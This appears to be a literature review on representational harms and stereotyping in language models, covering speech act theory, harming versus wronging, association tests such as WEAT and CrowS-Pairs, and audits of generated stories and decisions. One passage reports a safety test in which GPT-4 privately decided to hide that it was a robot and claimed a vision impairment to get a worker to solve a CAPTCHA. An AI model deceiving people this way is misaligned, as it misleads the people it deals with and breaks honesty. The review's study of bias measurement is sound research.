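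This approach handles sentence A better than speech act theory does. Some programs tend to label men by their jobs and women by their looks. Each label may be correct, but together they suggest that work matters more for men and appearance more for women. A thousand stories about Maria the cleaner could have a similar effect.

Katzman and colleagues also sorted existing tests into five kinds. Researchers can search for particular labels, compare how often groups receive each label, compare accuracy between groups, alter one feature of a picture to see whether the labels change, or examine the program's internal workings. Each kind of test can be used to measure any of the four types of harm. For example, a difference in accuracy on the label "doctor" might be evidence of stereotyping, while a difference on the label "human" would be demeaning. So nobody can tell from the method alone which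 harm a researcher meant to measure.

However, all five kinds of test examine the program or its training data, not the group's standing. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), which applies the same types of harm to programs that write captions, acknowledges that these harms are theoretical constructs that researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly either, but they have to show that their tests are related to it. The captioning study also concentrates on harm to the people in the pictures and leaves aside the people who read the captions. Those readers' opinions would have to change for the group's standing to fall in the way Katzman and colleagues describe.

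The remedies can also conflict. Removing gender labels avoids treating gender as a natural, fixed category, but it can leave people's gender unacknowledged, and a blind user may prefer an imperfect label to none.

The table applies the three proposals to Maria, assuming that the one about photographs extends to text.

| Case | Corvi and colleagues | Chien and Danks | Katzman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
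| Sentence A appears once | No harm to a group | Harm only if it changes someone's thoughts or feelings for the worse | Little or none |
| Maria is the cleaner in most of a thousand stories | The scheme needs adapting | Depends on the readers | Stereotyping |
| One person reads sentence B | Stereotyping, and therefore entrenchment | Depends on the reader | Stereotyping |
| The developer deletes sentence B unread | Entrenchment, if output alone is enough | No harm | Doubtful, since the harm works through people who see the text |

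### Can a program perform a speech act?

The speech act proposal also assumes that a program's output can be an act, which many philosophers doubt. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes a debate in which some deny that language models perform genuine speech acts, and others think the models may be able to make only assertions.

The usual objection is that a speech act requires an intention. According to Paul Grice's influential 1957 account, asserting something means intending the hearer to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give the example of ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants haven't asserted the sentence, even though it is true.

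Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), reaches the same conclusion without claiming that models lack intentions altogether. Tiehen argues that models trained on correlations can't understand causes. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that a day was 71% more likely to be rainy if the town's church had held prayers for rain during the month before. The probable reason is that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, but the correlation alone can't rule out that the prayers worked. Because beliefs and desires are partly defined by what they cause, Tiehen concludes that models can't understand minds either, and so can't form intentions about what a hearer will believe.

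Models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other minds, and Tiehen attributes this performance to a different mechanism from the one people use. The first premise is also disputable, particularly for models trained by trial and error, since they have more than correlations to learn from.

On the other side, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal this, then claimed to have a vision impairment. That looks at least something like an intention to deceive. Williams and Bayne add that chatbots can defend their claims, give reasons for them and take them back. They settle on a middle category, "proto-assertion", based on how people develop the ability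 to assert things.

Corvi and colleagues accept that models have no intentions, but argue that the meaning of a model's output depends instead on *uptake*, the process by which a human hearer interprets it. A user who reads sentence B understands it as an explanation of Maria's job, since people normally use "because" to explain things.

This is a sensible reply for a theory of harm, because text can spread an ideology even when nobody intends it. The justification account therefore doesn't depend on whether a model really asserts anything. But if readers supply the meaning, the same output may be a different act for different people. One user may read sentence B as a statement of fact about Maria's people, while another reads it as a portrait of a snobbish narrator.

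Intention matters more for deciding who is to blame. One suggestion is that a chatbot speaks for its company, much as a child speaks for the father who sent them to buy flour. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this can't settle who is responsible. The father knew what he was asking for, but probably nobody at the company decided that Maria's people were bad with books. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader idea of responsibility.

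### Is entrenchment a definition or a cause?

Suppose a developer tests a model by having it write a million stories, one of which contains sentence B, and deletes them all before anyone reads them. Has the low position of Maria's people become any more secure?

If producing a stereotyped sentence counts as entrenchment by definition, no study of readers could refute the claim that entrenchment has occurred. But the claim would also give us no reason to expect that anyone's opinions, job or safety had changed, and it would be hard to explain why a company should spend money on preventing it. If entrenchment instead depends on what happens after the model produces the sentence, we can't tell from the text alone whether it has occurred.

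Corvi and colleagues give support to both answers. They call entrenchment a real-world impact and observe that such impacts aren't always predictable from an utterance or its context, which sounds like a causal claim. But they also hold that a system entrenches a hierarchy whenever it produces stereotyping, demeaning or erasing text. That makes the effect automatic, just as a hearer who is asked about the salt automatically has a request to answer. In their scheme, a consequence that follows automatically from an act is an illocutionary effect, not a perlocutionary one.

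Corvi and colleagues apply a stricter standard to another harm, the loss of people's ability to take part in public debate, which Su Lin Blodgett included in an earlier list of representational harms. They classify this loss as a perlocutionary effect and conclude that researchers can't measure it from outputs alone. They recommend studying people's behaviour over time under different experimental conditions. Entrenchment is also a perlocutionary effect, so the same advice should apply to it.

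The idea of uptake adds to the difficulty. If an output has no meaning until someone interprets it, sentence B can't justify anything at the moment the model generates it. In a live chat, the user reads the output within seconds, so "the time of output" could reasonably include that reading, but the deleted stories have no such reader.

The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan offers a possible middle way in *Just Words* (2019). She argues that some speech *constitutes* harm and does not merely cause it. Caponetto (2021) explains that such speech sets a norm prescribing the harm, which comes about when people follow the norm. For example, a manager's announcement that cleaners may not eat in the canteen constitutes harm if the cleaners then start eating elsewhere. But Metapsychology's review of *Just Words* points out that constituting harm is one specific way of causing it, so even on this view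 someone has to check whether the cleaners followed the rule.

The proposal works better without the claim about timing. Researchers can still identify stereotyping as an act in the text, and treat entrenchment as a hypothesis about how that act affects people and institutions. Counting sentences like B would then be like counting bacteria in a well. Inspectors can close a well before anyone falls ill only because earlier research has connected the bacteria with disease, and stereotyped text needs the same kind of evidence.

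### Harming and wronging

Some people will feel that sentence B is objectionable even if it affects no one. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) offer a way to express this. They follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a *harm* as a setback to someone's interests and a *wrong* as unjust treatment.

Harm and wrong often occur together, but not always. An employee who loses a job in a justified round of layoffs is harmed but not wronged. Now suppose a company's hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because of the applicant's race, but the applicant gladly accepts an offer from another firm and would never have worked for the first one. The rejection was unjust even though it didn't set back the applicant's interests. This case is awkward for the learning account, which counts unequal treatment as harm whether or not it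 leaves anyone worse off.

Feinberg's definition also narrows what Chien and Danks can count as harm, because he held that unpleasant experiences are harmful only if they impede an interest. A moment's irritation at sentence B is not a harm, but giving up on university because of it would be. The definition is also comparative, so a person is harmed only if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. A user who would otherwise have spent the evening reading a novel full of the same stereotypes may not have been harmed.

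The claim that output alone entrenches a hierarchy may be more convincing as a claim that the output is wrong in itself. On this view, sentence B is unjust whoever reads it, because it treats Maria's people as inferior. No experiment on readers could refute this, but it would require a moral argument about what people owe one another, and it wouldn't support a prediction that society will become more unequal.

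A wrong also requires someone who commits it. Diberardino and colleagues note that an earthquake can harm people but can't wrong them, though shoddy construction can make the damage a wrong. If a language model isn't an agent, it is more like the earthquake, and the developer is more like the builder. Whether the developer has wronged anyone depends partly on what the developer intended and knew, so releasing a model that regularly writes sentences like B is worse than failing to foresee a single one.

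Diberardino and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should create a system they can reasonably expect to wrong people. If every stereotyped sentence is a wrong, that rule would forbid almost any general-purpose language model, since developers can be nearly certain that their model will write some. The paper's discussion of medical systems suggests a more workable standard, under which designers must make every reasonable effort to limit harm to patients, even though some harm will remain.

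## Tests of associations in models

A researcher who suspects that a model links a group to a trait can change only the group named in a prompt and see whether the response changes. These tests suit the learning account because they isolate the associations that, on that account, cause errors and unequal treatment. They are also inexpensive because researchers don't have to recruit employers, applicants or readers.

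### The word-embedding test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to look for associations in people. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys, and they tend to be faster and more accurate when the words that share a key fit a common stereotype. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) adapts the test to embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a program. Embeddings have no reaction times, so it uses *cosine similarity*, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

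The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four sets of words. X might contain words for men, Y words for women, A words about careers and B words about family. Each word w in X and Y gets a score:

s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

The effect size d then compares the two groups:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y together

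Here is an example with invented similarities.

| Word | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| boy | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| woman | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| girl | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The average is 0.10 for the male words and −0.10 for the female words, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.11, so d is about 1.79, close to the maximum of 2 for sets X and Y of equal size. If every s were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.79, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, and it can be large even when their averages are close together.

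Researchers check whether chance could explain the difference by reshuffling the words in X and Y and counting how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. Real tests use longer lists, but the four words here can be divided evenly between X and Y in six ways, and only the real split reaches 0.20, so the probability is one in six.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a set of embeddings trained on web text, and reproduced a range of human associations. Some were harmless, such as those about flowers and insects. Others concerned race and gender, and some matched how men and women were distributed across careers.

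The size of these associations is uncertain. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. WEAT's results also depend on which words the researchers choose.

### Paired sentences and questions

Language models assign probabilities to whole sentences, so later researchers could compare sentences directly. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known collections from 2020, consist of pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more stereotyped than the other.

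StereoSet keeps the group the same and changes the trait. In each test, the model chooses either between words within a sentence or between two possible next sentences. CrowS-Pairs instead changes the group, as in "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence about mansions. Because "mansions" and "trailer parks" aren't equally common in text, CrowS-Pairs compares only the probability of the words the two sentences share, given the group.

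For both collections, the final score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyped option. The ideal score is 50%.

BBQ, the question test on which recent models score close to 100%, asks about short passages that each describe people from two groups. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that there isn't enough information. In the other version, the passage contains the answer, and the test shows whether the model picks the stereotyped person anyway.

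A wrong answer on BBQ may not come from a stereotype, however. Jha, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Biased or Flawed*, gave questions about nationality to five open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. When a passage was ambiguous, the models rarely responded that it lacked the answer, scoring between 2% and 8%. But on average, only 18.5% of their responses matched a known stereotype. The models also did poorly on unanswerable questions from a general reading test. When the researchers trained models to say that a passage didn't contain the answer, without using any material aimed at bias, stereotyped answers fell by more than 60%.

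Knowing whether a stereotyped answer comes from a strong association or from poor reading comprehension helps a developer decide what to fix. It matters less to the person who receives the answer, which is equally wrong either way.

### Bias in models that pass the tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which seemed to have little bias left. It correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. On another benchmark it wrote about different groups with similar sentiment and emotion, and it treated groups almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to handle obvious questions about prejudice, much as people learn to give egalitarian answers to questionnaires, so they designed two less obvious tests.

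In the word association test, the model receives a list of words and writes one of two names or group labels after each. The score is:

bias = share of group a's words that fit its stereotype + share of group b's words that fit its stereotype − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means that every word went to the group it is stereotypically linked with, and −1 means that every word went to the other group. In one response, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were humanities or arts, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it divided eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words between "white" and "black". It gave all the pleasant words to "white" and all the unpleasant ones to "black", so the score is 1.

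The relative decision test measures whether these associations appear in a model's choices between people. In one prompt, the model writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In another, it writes profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and recommends one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. The score is the proportion of choices that disadvantage the marginalised group, so 0.5 means no bias.

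Bai and colleagues took 21 stereotypes from research on people: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that included age and disability. They tested eight models whose training was meant to align them with human values: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, three of Llama 2, and Alpaca. All are now old. The decision test alone used 33,600 different prompts, including variations in wording.

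On average across the models, each test found bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though not the same 19. The word test found none for Asian or Hispanic names, and the decision test found none for Buddhism or body weight. Race produced the strongest effects in both. The bias on sexual orientation was reversed, favouring gay people. Larger models tended to have stronger word associations, but size made no clear difference to decisions. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists.

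#### From associations to decisions

The researchers gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt to test whether its associations were correlated with its decisions. A one-unit rise in the association score, from balanced to fully stereotyped, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (a coefficient of 0.986 in a logistic regression). If GPT-4 decided against the marginalised group half the time at a score of 0, it would do so about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

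This is the closest link between associations and decisions in any of these tests, but the design made one more likely to appear. GPT-4's own word associations were already in the prompt when it made its decision, and models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, as they did in Wu and colleagues' hiring game. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance may make the decisions less realistic, but they also see it as a reason to match bias tests to the decisions they are meant to predict.

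#### Why the usual tests missed it

The format of the questions explains much of the gap. BBQ lets a model answer that it can't tell, and a question about which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough is obviously a test for bias. A question about who should run the wedding workshop looks harmless, and the bias appears only over many such choices.

GPT-4 was much less biased when the researchers described only one person and asked for a yes or no, instead of asking it to compare two people. It agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science and 100% of the time that they should study humanities. One explanation the researchers suggest, but didn't test, is that training models on people's choices between pairs of answers might strengthen biases in comparisons. GPT-4 also largely failed to notice the bias when they asked it to check its own responses.

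The word test may measure which stereotypes a model has learned rather than how it tends to behave. A prompt that requires a choice between "white" and "black" for the word "horrible" has no good answer, and anyone who knows the stereotype can guess what the list is about. Bai and colleagues partly accept this objection. They don't want a model without any such associations, because it couldn't recognise stereotypes. They recommend the test as a first sign of where to look.

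### Does the test measure stereotyping?

The practitioners mainly doubted the *validity* of published tests, meaning whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. A test can give consistent results and still not be valid.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, divide measurement into four steps, following earlier work:

1. Identify the broad concern, such as stereotyping.
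2. Define it precisely enough to break it into measurable parts.
3. Write a procedure for scoring examples.
4. Apply the procedure to data.

They argue that researchers often go straight from the concern to the scoring procedure, so nobody can say whether the resulting number is the right one. In a related example, Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2026) argue in *Rethinking Research on Stereotypes* that confusing stereotypes with bias, an inclination for or against someone, has led to inconsistent benchmarks.

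*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two tests of how programs match pronouns to occupations, WinoBias and Winogender. The title comes from a StereoSet item that begins with someone saying they like Norwegian salmon. The model then chooses between two sentences about an exchange student, one describing a star of art shows and plays and the other a star of the football team. StereoSet labels the item as a test of racial stereotypes.

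This item misspells "Norwegian" and treats a nationality as a race. Its opening sentence is about a fish, and neither continuation relates to it. Norwegians aren't a historically disadvantaged group, and it's unclear which student a fair model should prefer.

The researchers listed such flaws, and four of the researchers then checked a random sample of 100 pairs from each collection except Winogender, where they checked all 120. The table gives the share of pairs with no flaws, and the share that would have none if someone corrected basic problems such as spelling and inconsistent wording.

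| Test | No flaws | No flaws after basic corrections |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar enough to answer | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, general knowledge needed | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

These estimates are based on a strict standard, and a pair with a missing comma may still help detect some bias. But better proofreading would have fixed few of the pairs. Most of the remaining problems come from the missing definition. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American one, and a StereoSet item concerns whether a civil servant is a bureaucrat or a beekeeper at heart. Another item contrasts saving Ethiopian children with killing them, so a model should not prefer each option half the time.

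A subtler example in StereoSet tests whether a model prefers to call a mother "caring" or "mean". Preferring "caring" isn't harmful in itself, but Blodgett and colleagues point out that it is harmful to believe mothers are more caring than fathers, because that belief helps to devalue work in the home. StereoSet can't detect this belief, which is the kind the justification account is about, because it changes the trait and never compares mothers with fathers.

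The tests' scoring has problems too. Every pair counts equally, however serious the stereotype. A model that would almost never write either sentence can get the same score as one that writes both constantly. In slides about the paper, Blodgett and colleagues also question the 50% target, since a model could meet it while producing stereotypes fairly often. They argue that without a definition based on how stereotypes support social hierarchies, no one can know whether the scores measure harmful stereotypes at all.

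### Do association scores predict behaviour?

Even a valid measure of associations would matter to the learning account mainly as a way to predict how a system will behave in use. Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that associations exist, but other researchers began using it to predict bias in systems built on embeddings. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether WEAT could predict that bias.

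Researchers trained embeddings in English and Spanish, then made them more or less biased, either by changing the balance of the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They used each version in a program that either worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech. If WEAT were a good predictor, a higher score would reliably go with a larger gap in errors between groups.

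WEAT scores did not reliably track how unequal a program's errors were. The clearest positive relationship was in the pronoun task with one method of making embeddings, and it disappeared with another method. For hate speech, most comparisons showed no relationship and a few showed a negative one. A developer could therefore reduce the WEAT score and leave the program's errors as unequal as before.

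Some of the disagreement came from measuring associations and practical bias with different words or datasets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association tests built from the words in the practical tasks. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 left a gap of around 0.1 in the pronoun program's accuracy score. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in practical tasks no longer did so when computed on a different dataset (r² = 0.025).

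#### Bedtime stories

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested models that write text, comparing what they call "trick tests" with three tasks closer to real use. Trick tests are artificial tasks designed to elicit bias, such as completing the words "accountant is" or working out whether "he" refers to a physician or a secretary. The three more realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English.

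The researchers measured gender and occupation in the same three ways for both kinds of task:

- *Neutrality* is the average distance from an even split between men and women, in either direction.
- *Skew* is the average lead of men over women.
- *Stereotype* is the average lead of the gender that people associate with the job.

The three measures can give very different scores. If every nurse is a woman and every mechanic is a man, skew is 0, but neutrality and stereotype are both 1. If every nurse and every mechanic is a man, skew and neutrality are both 1, but stereotype is 0.

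"Bias in Language Models: Beyond Trick Tests and Toward RUTEd Evaluation" reports tests of seven models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, on 40 occupations. The middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased of the three on all three trick tests, but in only two of nine comparisons on realistic tasks. A size picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar.

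Results on the realistic tasks didn't match each other either. A model that did well on bedtime stories could do badly on user profiles, so a company can't just replace BBQ with a story test and apply the result to everything. Seven models and one kind of bias are too few to settle the general question, but the pattern fits the embedding studies, in which association scores were most useful when they closely matched the task.

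#### Chilean surnames

A more recent study, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), tested decisions directly. It used Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated in the wealthy neighbourhoods of Santiago. To measure associations, the study gave eight models only a surname and had them divide 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status. To measure decisions, it had them score 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared in otherwise identical versions with an elite surname, a common surname or no name.

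| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on decisions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

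Surnames hardly affected the decisions of the models with the strongest associations, and the largest effect in favour of elite names came from a model with one of the weakest. For five of the eight models, the results ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between the two columns of raw scores was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With only eight models, the true relationship could still be fairly strong in either direction, but the correlation across 80 combinations of surnames and models was close to zero (r = 0.065). Abdullah X had planned to repeat the test in English and with multiple runs, but cancelled because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75.

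These results conflict less with those of Bai and colleagues than they seem to, because the tasks differed. GPT-4 had to choose between two people with no good reason to prefer either. The models in the surname study scored one applicant at a time and had four kinds of relevant evidence. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged people one at a time. Associations may influence decisions most when a model has little other relevant information. For the learning account, this means that whether associations lead to unequal treatment should be tested in each system.

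### A depiction measured as a probability

Researchers can also use association tests in place of measuring the harm described by the other account, the justification of social hierarchy. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) defines representational harm as damage done through the symbolic depiction and categorisation of social groups. It then measures how likely ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, is to fill a blank with certain words.

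Soetan took 98 sentences from real notes and inserted eight combinations of race and gender. One template describes a patient who "became [blank]" when staff tried to move them. The study compares the probability of a word such as "agitated" for each group with its probability for white men:

score = log p(word | sentence about the group) − log p(word | same sentence about a white man)

ClinicalBERT gave lower probabilities to "requested", "agreed" and "declined" for Black patients than for white patients, which Soetan interprets as depicting Black patients as passive. Yet "requested" and "declined" were more common in Black patients' notes. Overall, Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant differences were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes, and concludes that the model mostly generated the bias itself.

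That would be an important result for the learning account, which predicts that associations follow the training text. But the paper's numbers are questionable. It also gives the total as 17 significant differences, and its tables list 17. At least 13 of those run against the frequencies it reports, so the general pattern may still hold. The paper reports that all 17 passed a correction for multiple comparisons, but two had p-values of 0.050, which could pass only if the correction left out the comparisons that weren't significant. The frequencies also cover whole notes, while the model predicts words in particular sentences.

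The measurement also doesn't match the definition. Doctors don't read the probability of a missing word, so nothing in the measurement depicts a patient to anyone. The study also treats differences in both directions as harmful. It counts both a lower probability of "agitated" for Black patients and a higher one for Hispanic men as demeaning, and a lower probability of "confused" for Hispanic patients as erasure. By that standard, only a model with no differences could avoid harming someone.

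Soetan cites a 2018 experiment in which the wording of medical records affected doctors' attitudes and treatment decisions. A study of notes that a model had written could build on that experiment. Connecting ClinicalBERT's probabilities to it would require showing, at least, that they change what appears in a record and that the change affects the reader.

### Scoring sentences A and B

Researchers can use an association score to show that a model responds differently to two groups when everything else in the prompt is the same. They can also use it to compare copies of a model before and after training, or to choose which decisions to examine more closely. Such scores are enough to support the learning account's claim that models acquire associations.

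The score can't identify a justification, as the two sentences about Maria show. Suppose a researcher uses the CrowS-Pairs method to compare each sentence with the same sentence about Emily. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence | Probability of the other words, given "Maria" | Given "Emily" | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she was the office cleaner | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.69 |
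| B: the same, because her people were better with their hands | 0.000000000002 | 0.000000000001 | 0.69 |

Sentence B is longer, so it is much less likely with either woman's name, but the version with Maria is again twice as likely as the other. Both sentences therefore get the same score, and each counts as one stereotyped preference in the final percentage.

To test whether a model favours explanations that make a person's social position look natural or deserved, a researcher could keep the person and her job the same and change the explanation. After "Maria was the office cleaner because", the researcher could compare the probability of endings about what her people are like with that of endings about schools that wouldn't recognise her diploma. The test would need many endings of each kind, since any single pair might differ in length or in how common its words are. The researcher would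 also have to define what makes an explanation count as justifying her position, and StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs lacked that kind of definition.

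## Studies of the stories, ratings and decisions that models produce

Audits give models the kinds of tasks that people bring to chatbots, such as writing a story, giving an opinion of a text or helping to choose between applicants, and examine the results. These tasks are closer to ordinary use than choosing between two sentences, which people rarely ask a chatbot to do.

An audit can find that a model links a group to a role, ranks one group below another, or gives a reason for a group's low position. The learning account predicts the links and the rankings. The justification account depends more on the reasons, which few audits have looked for.

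### Who helps and who needs help

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from five models available in 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their 100 prompts were about school, work and personal relationships, and none mentioned race, gender or sexuality. Half gave no character power over another, as in a story about a student who excels in science. The other half put one character in a stronger position, as when a star student mentors a struggling one.

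The researchers estimated characters' race from their first names, using voter records and other data. In these data 72.3% of people called Maria are Latino, so each Maria counted as 0.723 of a Latino character. They then calculated a *subordination ratio*:

R = p(group | weaker role) / p(group | stronger role)

A ratio of 1 means a group is equally common in both roles, and a higher ratio means it is more common in the weaker one. The table applies the same ratio to individual names in the school stories.

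| Name | Times as star student | Times as struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37.3 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184.4 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |

In the 75,000 school stories with unequal roles that models wrote, the struggling student was named Maria in about 18% and the star student was named Maria in about 0.5%. The earlier example of Maria the office cleaner was invented.

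Shieh and colleagues also compared groups across every combination of model, setting, race and gender. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters appeared more often in the weaker role in 104 of 120 combinations, compared with one of 30 for White characters.

Some of the ratios are very large, such as 1,308.6 for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. Ratios this large arise mostly because such names rarely appear in the stronger role. Juan was the star only 12 times, and another 12 such stories would have halved the ratio.

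The pattern also varied by setting. Asian women were more often the stronger character at school but the weaker one at work, with ratios of weaker to stronger portrayals of 0.45 and 3.75. PaLM 2 wrote more than a thousand stories about a star student called Amari, a name held mostly by Black people.

These results show more than association, because the prompts themselves put one character below the other. The models repeatedly gave the lower role, such as the struggling student, to the same groups. That pattern is a problem even though each story may be harmless on its own, since some character has to fill the role.

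### Why Maria struggles

Some of the stories also include something like a reason for one character's lower status. In one by Claude 2.0, John is the best student in his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has recently moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing Spanish, her native language. In one by ChatGPT 4, Ahmed, an engineering student from Cairo, is "cantankerous" and struggles with English until an American classmate helps him.

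In the 2024 paper, Shieh and colleagues wrote that such stories use foreignness "to justify the subordination of these characters". In a later version, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, they changed "justify" to "portray" but still argued that the stories place responsibility on the individual and leave out the institutions that produce inequality.

The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Two of the researchers read a subset of the stories to identify stereotypes, but the paper doesn't report how many stories explain a character's difficulties, or how they do so. Not all of its examples blame the character. In one, Jamal, a father of three, loses his job for reasons the story never gives, and a social worker called Sara arranges food deliveries and a payment plan for his electricity. A 100-word story about one person helping another also has little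 room to explain the history of the labour market.

The collection could support a better test, because it includes 5,939 school stories in which Sarah is the one who struggles. If Sarah has usually missed lessons through illness while Maria is usually slow to learn, the models explain the same position differently for different groups. If both are just bad at algebra, the case that the stories justify social hierarchy is much weaker.

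### Harmful associations in ten languages

*StereoTales* covers newer models and more kinds of people. It examines over 650,000 stories that 23 models wrote in 10 languages. Each prompt specified one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Other models then recorded which further characteristics each story gave the character.

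The researchers measured each link by its *lift*:

lift = p(characteristic B | characteristic A) / p(characteristic B)

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 10% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2. The researchers counted only associations that had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant. They found 1,580 different associations.

The researchers recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge which of the models' associations were harmful. Each person rated 50 associations on a five-point scale for whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype. About 15% of the associations had a median rating of at least 4, the threshold for counting as harmful. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts, 12 linked Jewish characters to finance, and three linked women to administrative jobs.

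Many of the harmful associations depended on the language of the prompt. When prompted in English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. They linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries. A company that tests its chatbot only in English could therefore miss many of the harmful associations that appear in other languages.

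The ratings add information to a bare count, but they are opinions about harm. The raters saw pairs of characteristics, not the stories, so they couldn't judge whether a story presented a character's position as natural. They all lived in one country, which also makes them less reliable judges of what an association means to readers of Hindi or Chinese. When they agreed that a pair "reinforces" a stereotype, they were predicting an effect on other people that the study didn't measure.

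The same models rated the associations, and their ratings broadly matched people's (a rank correlation of 0.62). But the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and overestimated it for gender. Developers who let a model judge its own output might therefore overlook stereotypes about poor or uneducated people, who already have low social status.

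Language models' stereotypes do not always reflect real differences between groups. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026), people described what they saw in abstract art and inkblots, and others predicted what members of certain groups would see. GPT-4o mini could tell Republicans' own descriptions from Democrats' only 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The figure was 65.0% for people's predictions and 90.4% for the model's own predictions. The model had predicted a sharp difference between groups that barely differed. This is the kind of error the learning account describes, although it does not rank either party below the other.

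### Rating the same text under another name

Companies and researchers increasingly use models to label texts as, for instance, aggressive or professional. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than four million such judgements from 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

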